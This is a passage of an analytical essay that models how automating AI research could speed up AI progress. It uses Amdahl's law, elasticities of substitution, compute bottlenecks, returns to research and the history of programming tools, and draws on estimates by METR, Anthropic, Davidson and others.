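The main reply is that better learning algorithms would need less data. People are a precedent, since an apprentice learns a trade from far fewer examples than a language model would need. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* considers it very plausible that an undiscovered approach could reach general superintelligence with dramatically less data and computation than language models use. If automated researchers found such an approach, a few months of recordings and practice might be enough to learn a job that now seems to need years of data. This reply is strongest for desk work, where companies already hold much of the relevant material and an AI can practise on a computer.

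The argument is weaker where the missing information doesn't exist yet. Anthropic expects the skills of automated AI researchers to transfer to other sciences, and robotics to follow soon after, but it notes that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Better algorithms could help researchers find a more promising drug or design a more informative trial, but they would still have to wait for the patients' results. Such delays don't necessarily undermine the case that AI will soon transform office work and much of science. Predictions that medicine or manufacturing will change just as fast need separate evidence about how quickly people can run the trials and build the machines.

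## Economic models of how faster research labour speeds up AI progress

A large speed-up in engineering can lead to a small speed-up in AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of research labour, better algorithms also require experiments, and algorithms are only one source of progress. Economic models split such an estimate into steps, making it easier to see which assumption people disagree about.

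### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law comes from computing, where it gives the speed-up of a whole program when engineers speed up only part of it. If p is the share of the work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week coding (p = 0.5), and an AI makes coding ten times as fast (s = 10). The coding now takes 2 hours instead of 20, and everything else still takes 20. The researcher finishes the week's work in 22 hours, about 1.8 times as fast as before. Even if coding took no time, the other 20 hours would remain, so the speed-up could never exceed 2.

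The law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they tend to do more of whatever has become easier. A researcher who can get working code in minutes may run a quick test instead of spending a morning working out what it would show.

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, points out that code output couldn't have risen this much if staff had kept the same mix of work. If coding had been half the job, for example, the other half would have kept code output from more than doubling. So either staff changed the mix, or much of the new code is padding or isn't worth much.

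Kwa's model allows for a changing mix by using the elasticity of substitution, a number that says how easily one input can replace another. Here the inputs are coding and the rest of a researcher's work. With σ for the elasticity, the uplift across the whole job is

uplift = (p × s^(σ−1) + 1 − p)^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0, coding and other work are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. For the researcher above, the uplift rises from 1.8 at σ = 0 to 2.3 at σ = 0.5 and 5.5 at σ = 2. (At exactly σ = 1 the formula becomes s^p, which gives 3.2.)

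Kwa concludes that coding agents alone had probably made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. If σ = 1 and coding was half the job, an eightfold rise in code output implies a productivity uplift of √8, or 2.8. Kwa lowers this a little because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, objected that AI's code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. The real increase in code output would then be roughly 2.5-fold, and the same formula would give an uplift of 1.6.

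### Labour and experiments

Faster researchers still need chips to find out which of their ideas work. Economists describe this kind of dependence with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. The simplest one that fits the case, called Cobb–Douglas, is

speed of algorithmic progress = L^α × C^(1−α)

L is research labour and C is experiment compute, each measured as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been. The weight α, between 0 and 1, measures how much labour matters. If labour and compute matter equally, α is 0.5, and ten times the labour with the same compute makes algorithmic progress √10 (about 3.2) times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research puts slightly more weight on labour, with α = 0.55, which raises the speedup to about 3.5 times.

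Algorithmic progress then has to be combined with growth in training computation. If each has been supplying half of AI progress, and only algorithms speed up, 3.2 becomes (3.2 + 1)/2, or 2.1. So even a tenfold uplift to all research labour only about doubles the pace of AI progress. If AI speeds up coding alone, the effect is much smaller:

| How many times faster | Fixed mix of work (σ = 0) | Flexible mix (σ = 1) |
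|---|---|---|
| Coding | 10 | 10 |
| All research labour | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| AI progress | 1.2 | 1.4 |

In these models, a tenfold uplift means each researcher does everything ten times as fast. This is better than having ten times as many researchers, because large teams duplicate work and wait for one another, a loss economists call "stepping on toes".

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) imagine an AI company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This gives the company 900 times the labour. With α = 0.5, the extra speed makes algorithmic progress 5.5 times as fast (30^0.5). The extra copies multiply progress by only 2.8 (30^0.3), because Davidson and Houlden raise the number of copies to the power 0.6 to account for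 duplicated work. Together, the extra speed and copies make progress 15 times as fast.

Davidson and Houlden compared this answer with others, including surveys of AI researchers, which pointed to speed-ups of 10 to 28 times. They settled on a median speed-up of 8 times and a range from 2 to 32. They chose lower numbers partly because less capable AI will have found some of the easiest improvements before a company can automate all of its research.

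All of these figures depend on the Cobb–Douglas formula, in which the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is exactly 1 and extra labour can speed up progress without limit. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a more general formula that allows other values. Below 1, the speed-up from extra labour is limited. At 0.5 with equal weights, for example, the formula becomes 1/(0.5/L + 0.5/C), which has the same form as Amdahl's law. With compute fixed, ten times the labour makes algorithmic progress only 1.8 times as fast, and no amount of labour can more than double it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this kind of limit one of the strongest objections to the idea of such an explosion.

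### From a doubled pace back to uplift

The same steps also work in reverse, to infer the uplift that would explain a measured change in AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic's models have lately been improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

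Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asks how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to produce this result. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her calculation has three steps:

1. If training computation grew no faster than before, better algorithms must account for all of the extra progress, and so must have improved more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.
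2. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the speed-up in algorithmic progress is the square root of the uplift to labour. Reversing this means squaring 2 to 3, which gives an uplift of 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. The number of human researchers is still growing at about its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more help just to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to perhaps 10.

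She calls the final figure very uncertain, but notes that it is close to the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report.

The table below shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. It starts from a doubling of overall progress, with algorithms supplying half of earlier progress, equal weights for labour and compute, and experiment compute staying on its earlier trend. Each later row changes one assumption. No row includes Cotra's third step.

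| Change | Algorithmic progress | Uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 times as fast | 9 |
| Overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Overall progress is 3 times as fast | 5 | 25 |
| Algorithms supplied two-thirds of earlier progress | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.55 | 3 | 7.4 |
| AI caused only half of the extra progress | 2 from AI | 4 |
| Experiment compute rose as much as labour | 3 | 3 |
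| Elasticity between labour and compute is 0.5 | 3 | Impossible through labour alone |

The measured pace matters most, because squaring magnifies any error in it. METR's range for it runs from 1.3 to 3, and the two ends imply uplifts that differ by a factor of ten. The match with the staff's reports is therefore weaker support than it looks, since a wide range of reported uplifts would have fitted the measurement about as well.

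The assumption about experiment compute is also doubtful. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to give them more chips. If labour and compute both triple, algorithmic progress triples too, without a ninefold uplift. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of 80%. AI is still an indirect cause of the rest on this account, because the company adds chips in response to its researchers' AI-driven productivity gains. But the distinction matters for forecasting, because a company can't keep increasing its experiment compute as quickly as it can copy software.

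Training computation might also have grown faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers this as an explanation for an earlier burst of progress at Anthropic. An unusually large increase in the computation used to train one model brings forward gains that later models would have made, and the company can't repeat such an increase every few months.

Kwa's calculation works forwards from code output and gives a much lower uplift than Cotra's. Under the assumptions in the table's first row, an uplift of 2.8 would make overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast, at the bottom of METR's range. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, because Kwa was writing in July 2026, four months before Cotra, and counted only AI's help with code. But until better data narrow the gap, the doubled pace is weak evidence for any particular uplift.

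### Whether the gain sustains itself

For progress to keep accelerating, better AI has to increase research labour faster than the remaining problems get harder. Eth and Davidson summarise these two effects in one number, r, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative input is all the effort put into the field so far, so 200 people working for one year add as much as 100 people working for two. Software "doubles" when the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or when the AI improves in another way that helps research by the same amount.

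Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. For software to double again, cumulative input has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the previous doubling also doubled the number of automated researchers, who get through the work twice as fast. Compared with the previous doubling, the next one takes

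2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long

If r = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress slows down. If r = 1, the pace stays the same.

In Eth and Davidson's own example, research consists of writing papers. A company starts with one automated researcher who writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double software for the first time. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, even though the number of researchers keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. In that case, the total time never exceeds 8 months, however many doublings there are. (In reality, physical limits would end the process.)

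The table shows how long software would take to improve about a thousandfold, or ten doublings, if the first doubling took a month.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.7 months |

At r = 0.7, progress would gradually slow, but software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year. Eth and Davidson think this is perhaps comparable to how much leading AI systems now improve each year from all sources, but the improvement would start from AI that could already automate its own development.

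The formula leaves out duplicated work. Davidson and Houlden include it by multiplying the exponent by a number p (not the p in Amdahl's law), which is 0.3 under their median assumptions. At r = 2, each doubling then takes 0.9 times as long as the last instead of 0.71. The change also weakens slowdowns, so at r = 0.5, ten doublings would take about two and a half years instead of 85. r still determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but the strength of the effect also depends on how well many AI researchers can work in parallel.

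The value of r also affects Cotra's third step. If Anthropic's faster pace has already produced one doubling of software beyond the old trend, keeping up that pace takes 2^(1/r) times as much labour, assuming compute stays on its old trend. Her initial range of 4 to 9 would then become 8 to 18 at r = 1, and about 6 to 13 at r = 2.

A software intelligence explosion requires two conditions besides r above 1. First, people must no longer be a bottleneck, because the formula assumes that doubling software doubles all the research labour, including the judgment that people now supply. Second, the process must begin far enough below the physical limits of software, because r falls to zero as software approaches them. Davidson and Houlden guess that after full automation, software could become between a million and ten thousand trillion times as efficient before reaching those limits. They describe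 this as their most uncertain input.

Training time could also slow progress, because an automated researcher can't use a better model until that model has finished training. Eth and Davidson reply that a company could use some of its efficiency gains to make each run shorter. If the first run took two months and each later run took three-quarters as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into eight months. Shortening the runs would leave less of the gains for making models more capable, so progress would accelerate more slowly.

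### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

Davidson and Houlden think that returns to research diminish more steeply in most fields than in AI software. They cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up the regular doubling of transistors per chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

This shows that ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. Over four decades, chip density doubled roughly 20 times, about once every two years, while the number of researchers doubled a little more than four times. That suggests an r of about 5. Eth and Davidson report similar estimates of 5 to 7 for computation per dollar, though they warn that these may be too high because manufacturing experience and larger factories also lowered prices. Automated research can therefore accelerate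 even if each new idea takes more work than the last, as long as labour grows faster than the difficulty.

For software, Eth and Davidson rely mainly on estimates by Epoch AI. In image recognition, Epoch found that the efficiency of training doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research input, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for the data efficiency of game-playing systems, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Epoch measured research input for image recognition by the number of people publishing on the subject, which doesn't account for their skill or how many chips they had.

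Eth and Davidson first raise the estimate to between 1 and 4, because efficiency figures leave out many improvements in what AI can do. They then reduce it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers had more and more chips for experiments while they made the historical gains. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming hardware stays fixed and nobody deliberately slows the process.

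Davidson and Houlden reach a median of 1.2 by adjusting the image-recognition figure one step at a time:

| Adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the first stage of training | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for new ideas on ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
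| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The estimate of r is above 1 only because of the upward adjustments, which have the weakest evidence. The first doubles r, based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of how much people differ in productivity. Without that doubling, r would be about 0.6 and progress would slow down. But leaving out the adjustment for larger hardware would raise r to about 2.1. Davidson and Houlden's range of 0.4 to 3.6 is therefore more informative than their median, and they say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

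Their simulations give about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. The simulations start when AI can replace every researcher, so these percentages don't include uncertainty about whether or when that will happen.

Erdil and Barnett, who also doubt that AI research will be automated early, are sceptical that a software intelligence explosion would produce more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. One order of magnitude is about two years of progress at the rate Aschenbrenner reported, which was half an order of magnitude a year. Such a gain would be noticeable, but much smaller than the five orders of magnitude he forecast.

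The historical data can't settle this disagreement, because the number of AI researchers and the supply of chips grew together. If the extra chips caused most of the progress, adding labour without adding chips would achieve much less than the estimates of r imply. More recent evidence suggests otherwise. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no diminishing returns at Anthropic strong enough to stop progress from accelerating further. But this evidence covers only a short period at one company whose supply of chips was growing, so we can infer little from it about what would happen with a fixed supply.

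In practice, AI companies will probably keep adding chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, estimate a roughly 50% chance that software improvements alone would sustain acceleration. They raise this to about 75% if AI also designs better chips, and to 90% if AI and robots build the chips too, because the values of r for each process add together. These higher figures are less useful for predicting the next few years, because a company can install better software on its existing chips almost immediately, but a better chip design has no effect until the chips are made in large numbers.

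## Estimates of how far computing power limits the speed-up

The most serious objection to premise 3, the claim that automating AI research would greatly speed up AI progress, is that a shortage of chips could limit the speed-up. Researchers have to test a new training method to know whether it works, and tests need chips. A company that automates its researchers gets many more ideas and much more code, but no extra chips to test them on. It may even have fewer for testing, because the automated researchers run on chips too. If its chips were already in constant use, it could end up with a longer queue of experiments and about the same number of results.

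Experiments already seem to use most of the computing power that goes into developing AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. They found no public figures for how much compute companies use for running AI researchers.

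If the supply of chips limits how fast AI progresses, AI would keep improving, but not much faster than before. The total stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year.

### How well labour can replace experiments

How much a shortage of compute limits the speed-up depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute. If it is high, more researchers can make up for fewer experiments by designing each one better and learning more from it. If it is low, extra researchers soon end up waiting for results.

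The table shows how many times faster algorithmic progress becomes, assuming labour and compute start with equal weights. In the last column, the company uses half its experiment chips to run the automated researchers.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | 10 times the labour, half the experiment compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 2.2 |
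| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the company in the last column progresses more slowly than it did before automation, and it would do better to divert fewer chips.

Kwa guesses that research and development as a whole will double in speed once researchers are about 3.5 times as productive, which fits an elasticity of 1 with a weight of about 0.55 on labour. But other elasticities give similar answers at an uplift that small. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.5 gives a speed-up of 1.6 times, and an elasticity of 2.58 gives 2.1 times. The speed-ups that companies see today are therefore weak evidence about the elasticity, even though it makes an enormous difference once AI can supply a thousand times the labour.

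### Evidence from AI companies' spending

The main attempt to measure the elasticity is Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They gathered figures on headcount, wages, training compute and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. This gave them 27 observations between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

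Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have bought much more compute per employee. For example, if compute becomes 10% cheaper relative to wages, compute per employee rises by about 20% with an elasticity of 2 and doesn't change with an elasticity of 0.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute in two ways. Measuring compute as a plain amount of computation gave 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily. Measuring it as the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model that the computation would allow gave −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

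The answers differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions. A unit of computation became cheaper relative to wages, but frontier models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive. Over the same period, wages fell as a share of spending. If the price of a unit of computation is the one that matters, companies were replacing staff with compute, but if the price of a near-frontier experiment matters, they probably couldn't manage without the experiments. The disagreement is therefore about whether an experiment of a fixed size stays informative as frontier models grow.

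Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour is above 1, a software intelligence explosion is possible when r, Eth and Davidson's measure of the returns to research, is above 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1 and the two inputs have equal weights, r has to be above 2, where r is measured without adjusting for the fixed supply of chips. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion happens only if each advance makes the next so much easier that even a fixed human staff would eventually cause one, which they consider fairly implausible.

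The contrast between the two estimates held up in several checks, such as leaving out 2024 or using only DeepMind's data. But when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the critical value of 1, though not by a statistically significant amount.

The data on experiment compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu took the ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies a ratio of nine to one. Using the wrong ratio would not affect Whitfill and Wu's two estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but both could be wrong if it changed a lot. This is especially true of the second, because a constant ratio means that the number of frontier experiments never changes in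 the data.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They try to avoid the problem by estimating how much each gain in AI capability raises research productivity, whatever the mechanism. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their calculation, acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and they think the figure has been rising. The estimate relies on engineers' reports of how much more productive AI makes them, so it is no more accurate than those reports.

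### Where past algorithmic progress came from

Automated researchers could probably keep finding gains with the chips they have if past gains came from testing many small ideas, each using little compute. A fixed stock of chips would limit them much more if those gains depended on ever larger training runs.

Even the size of the gains is uncertain. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models with no benchmarks in common. They then separated the improvement due to extra training compute from that due to better software. According to Epoch AI, they found that efficiency rose about sixfold a year.

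An earlier study put the gain from algorithmic progress at threefold a year for the first stage of training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts it at 16- to 60-fold a year. That estimate uses the model that has reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far, and it includes gains from later stages of training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cautions that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten.

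In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which changes produced the gains. The study behind the threefold figure had implied that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed to match its original performance. Most of the improvements had raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. All of them together made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older kind of network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so small improvements may not build on one another as well as Anthropic's argument about incremental progress suggests.

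The researchers then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that the switch from LSTMs to Transformers gave a 352-fold gain. A better rule for dividing computation between a larger network and more text multiplied that gain by 3.7, and everything else they counted multiplied it by another 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

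This is a long extrapolation. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, and the study leaves out reinforcement learning, which has produced many of the gains since 2023. But Patel and Han (2026) also found modest gains at small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, they trained small models using public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, and efficiency improved only 1.57-fold a year. One explanation they offer is that many gains appear only in larger models.

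If the value of a discovery grows with scale, a company with a fixed stock of chips will get less from each discovery than the historical record suggests. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but thinks the effect is small, and illustrates it with invented numbers. A company's 2026 model uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. With fixed chips, the fairer test is to apply the new methods to the 2025 budget of 10²⁵. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that smaller model, the new methods are only 2.5 times as efficient.

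In this example, the estimate of r falls by about a quarter. That could matter a lot when the central estimate is barely above 1, although Davidson and Houlden's figure of 1.2 already includes a reduction for a similar reason. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which algorithmic progress depends so closely on investment in compute that software alone can't produce runaway growth. This is an assumption of the model, so it isn't further evidence for the objection.

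Uncertainty about efficiency also affects forecasts. A software intelligence explosion happened in 49% of the simulations in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than all the other inputs combined. The model leaves out experiment compute, though Tadepalli notes that a shortage of it could prevent an explosion. The 49% estimate is therefore probably too high if labour is a poor replacement for experiments.

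Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has access to data that outside researchers lack. In his December 2026 statement, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, concluded that progress could keep speeding up without much larger training runs as AI does more of the research on algorithms.

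Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because a company may need only a modest final training run if it has already used a lot of compute to find efficient methods. Kaplan's evidence counts against the view that capabilities come mainly from bigger training runs, but not against the objection about experiments.

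### Getting more from the same chips

Eth and Davidson give several reasons to think that automated researchers could work around a shortage of compute. Better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. If someone could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, for instance, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Automated researchers could also look for bugs before starting an experiment, stop it as soon as they had the important results, and analyse every result in depth. They could spend more time on work that needs little compute, such as improving prompts or building tools around a finished model.

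Some of these replies hold even if the elasticity is 0. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month. Bugs ruin 40 of them, and another 40 test ideas that a better researcher would have rejected, so only 20 are useful. Automated researchers who avoided all this waste would run 100 useful experiments on the same chips, five times as many. This is within the range of savings Aschenbrenner's colleagues guessed.

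But a laboratory can eliminate its waste only once. After that, the number of useful results again depends on the number of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some engineering gains are limited in a similar way. If a company's low-level code gets 50% of the possible performance out of its chips, better code can at most double that performance.

Learning about large models from small ones has no such obvious ceiling. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, researchers who can extrapolate reliably from that size can run 1,000 useful experiments with the compute needed for one at full size. If AI kept getting better at extrapolation, the effect would be the same as a growing supply of chips.

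The main answer to this reply is that results at small scale often don't carry over to larger scales. OpenAI's predictions were about GPT-4, a larger model of a familiar kind, and it is harder to predict whether a new design will overtake the old one. Researchers have also made expensive mistakes with familiar designs. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting too much of any extra computation into larger networks and too little into more text, partly because they relied on small models. Researchers published a better rule in 2022, and according to Gundlach and colleagues, that change was worth a factor of 3.7 by 2023.

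Researchers can also miss good ideas if they test only on small models. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some methods might make small models worse but large models better, so a shortage of compute could stop researchers from discovering them. Eth and Davidson similarly concede that once frontier models are the size of some future GPT-12, training a model the size of GPT-3 may reveal very little.

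How much computing power limits the speed-up probably varies between kinds of research. Patel and Han credit Greenblatt with observing that many past improvements in training data look like ones automated researchers could find by trial and error, for instance by training models on differently filtered text and comparing them. In Patel and Han's experiments, better data contributed more than better model design (12-fold against 3.7-fold), so such improvements would account for a large part of past progress. But they suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from lower-quality text.

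The Chinese company DeepSeek provides a partial test of how much progress is possible with limited chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that DeepSeek trained its 671-billion-parameter V3 model with 2.788 million chip-hours, despite export controls that restricted its access to the best chips. About 2,000 chips could do that in two months. This figure covers only the final training run, not the experiments that preceded it, so it is stronger evidence that better methods can reduce training compute than that DeepSeek needed few experiments to find them.

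### The months that training takes

If researchers can confirm an important change only in a full training run that takes three months, they can run at most four such tests in sequence each year, no matter how many of them there are. More chips would let them run more tests at the same time, but they would still have to wait for the results of each round before starting the next.

Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten each training run, but how much this helps depends on how quickly the runs shrink. A company might divide a 30-fold gain in efficiency between a run that takes a third as long and a model that is effectively ten times larger. A series that starts with a two-month run could take up to eight months in total if each run takes three-quarters as long as the last, or up to 20 months if each takes 90% as long.

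Companies already weigh an earlier finish against the cost of chips when they choose how long to train a model. A shorter run becomes more attractive when the model is likely to be out of date within weeks. Some improvements, such as better tools around a model, need no new training run. Davidson estimates that the need to retrain would make the period between automated AI research and superhuman AI one to three times as long.

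Training time is therefore a weaker objection than the shortage of experiments. It could stretch a few months of rapid progress to a year or two, which would give governments and companies more time to react. It wouldn't much change a forecast that transformative AI will arrive within a decade.

### An experiment to measure the elasticity

Cunningham and colleagues' ideal test would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare their progress. Random assignment matters because companies normally give the most chips to the teams and projects they expect to do best.

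Teams would have to differ greatly in labour or compute for a comparison between them to indicate the elasticity. Assuming equal weights, doubling a team's labour would make it 1.3 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.5 times as fast at 2.58, a gap that ordinary variation between projects could easily hide. Cutting a team's experiment compute to a tenth while keeping the same staff would be more informative, because its progress would fall to 46% of its former pace at an elasticity of 2.58, 32% at 1 and 18% at 0.5.

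The company would also need to test the teams' best ideas in large models. Otherwise, it would only learn how well researchers with few chips can improve small models. The trial would also have to last long enough for the teams to adapt. A team that suddenly loses 90% of its chips may do badly for a few months before it finds projects that need fewer chips, so a short trial would make compute look harder to replace than it is.

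Few companies would want to slow down their own researchers for this experiment. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, since a company can give one team ten times as many AI agents without hiring anyone. An even cheaper option would be to survey research managers about what they would expect to achieve with different amounts of staff and compute, though this would only collect their guesses.

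In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes measuring how AI developers allocate their compute and gives a snapshot of its own figures. If several companies published such figures every year, researchers could replace the fixed ratio of one third in Whitfill and Wu's study with real data. They would still have to account for each company choosing its own mix of staff and chips.

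## Earlier programming tools as a guide to what AI will do

Programmers have been automating parts of their own work since the 1950s. Compilers translate readable code into instructions a chip can carry out. Version control lets many people change the same code without overwriting each other's work. Open-source libraries provide code for common tasks, and sites such as Stack Overflow provide solutions to common problems. Deep-learning frameworks such as PyTorch calculate how to adjust a network's parameters during training, a calculation that researchers once had to work out and program for each new design.

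AI researchers have used all of these tools, and none of them set off runaway progress. In October 2025, Patel raised this point with Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla. Karpathy saw AI as part of a continuum that runs from code editors and search engines to AI agents, with people gradually doing less of the low-level work. He called self-improvement at AI companies "business as usual" and expected economic growth to stay at about 2% a year.

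### How large the earlier gains were

The best-known estimates of how much these tools raised productivity come from *No Silver Bullet* (1986), an essay by Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 operating system. Brooks wrote that most observers credited high-level programming languages with at least a fivefold gain. They thought that Unix and Interlisp, the first widely used systems in which programs shared libraries and file formats, had raised productivity by "integral factors", meaning that it at least doubled. Time-sharing, which gave programmers results at once instead of after a batch of jobs had finished, brought a major gain, but less than high-level languages had. Brooks also expected large savings from buying software instead of writing it, since a $100,000 package cost about as much as one programmer for a year. Open-source libraries later let programmers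 reuse code for free.

These are impressions rather than measurements. But if the gains from languages and shared environments multiplied, programmers became at least ten times as productive, and no explosion followed. Cotra's rough estimate of the uplift at Anthropic in 2026 is also about tenfold, so an uplift of that size needn't lead to an explosion.

But the earlier gain took about thirty years, or roughly 8% a year. It also didn't automatically produce further gains. A compiler can translate its own source code, and a better compiler will do so faster, but a person still has to think of the next improvement.

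The effect of any one tool on AI progress would also have been hard to see. Suppose a new framework doubles the speed of coding, and coding is half of a researcher's job. By Amdahl's law, the researcher becomes 1.33 times as productive. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, algorithmic progress becomes about 1.15 times as fast, and overall AI progress about 1.08 times as fast. Researchers would have adopted the framework over several years, so nobody could have distinguished the gain from normal variation in the field's progress.

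The history of programming tools is evidence against the idea that faster coding is enough to start an intelligence explosion. But no earlier tool did the rest of a researcher's job, so the history can't show what would happen if AI did. It also affects what should count as a speed-up, because the usual estimates of algorithmic progress cover years in which researchers were already gaining from new frameworks and libraries. If AI only replaces those gains as they run out, progress will continue at its old pace, as Karpathy expected.

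### Brooks's argument

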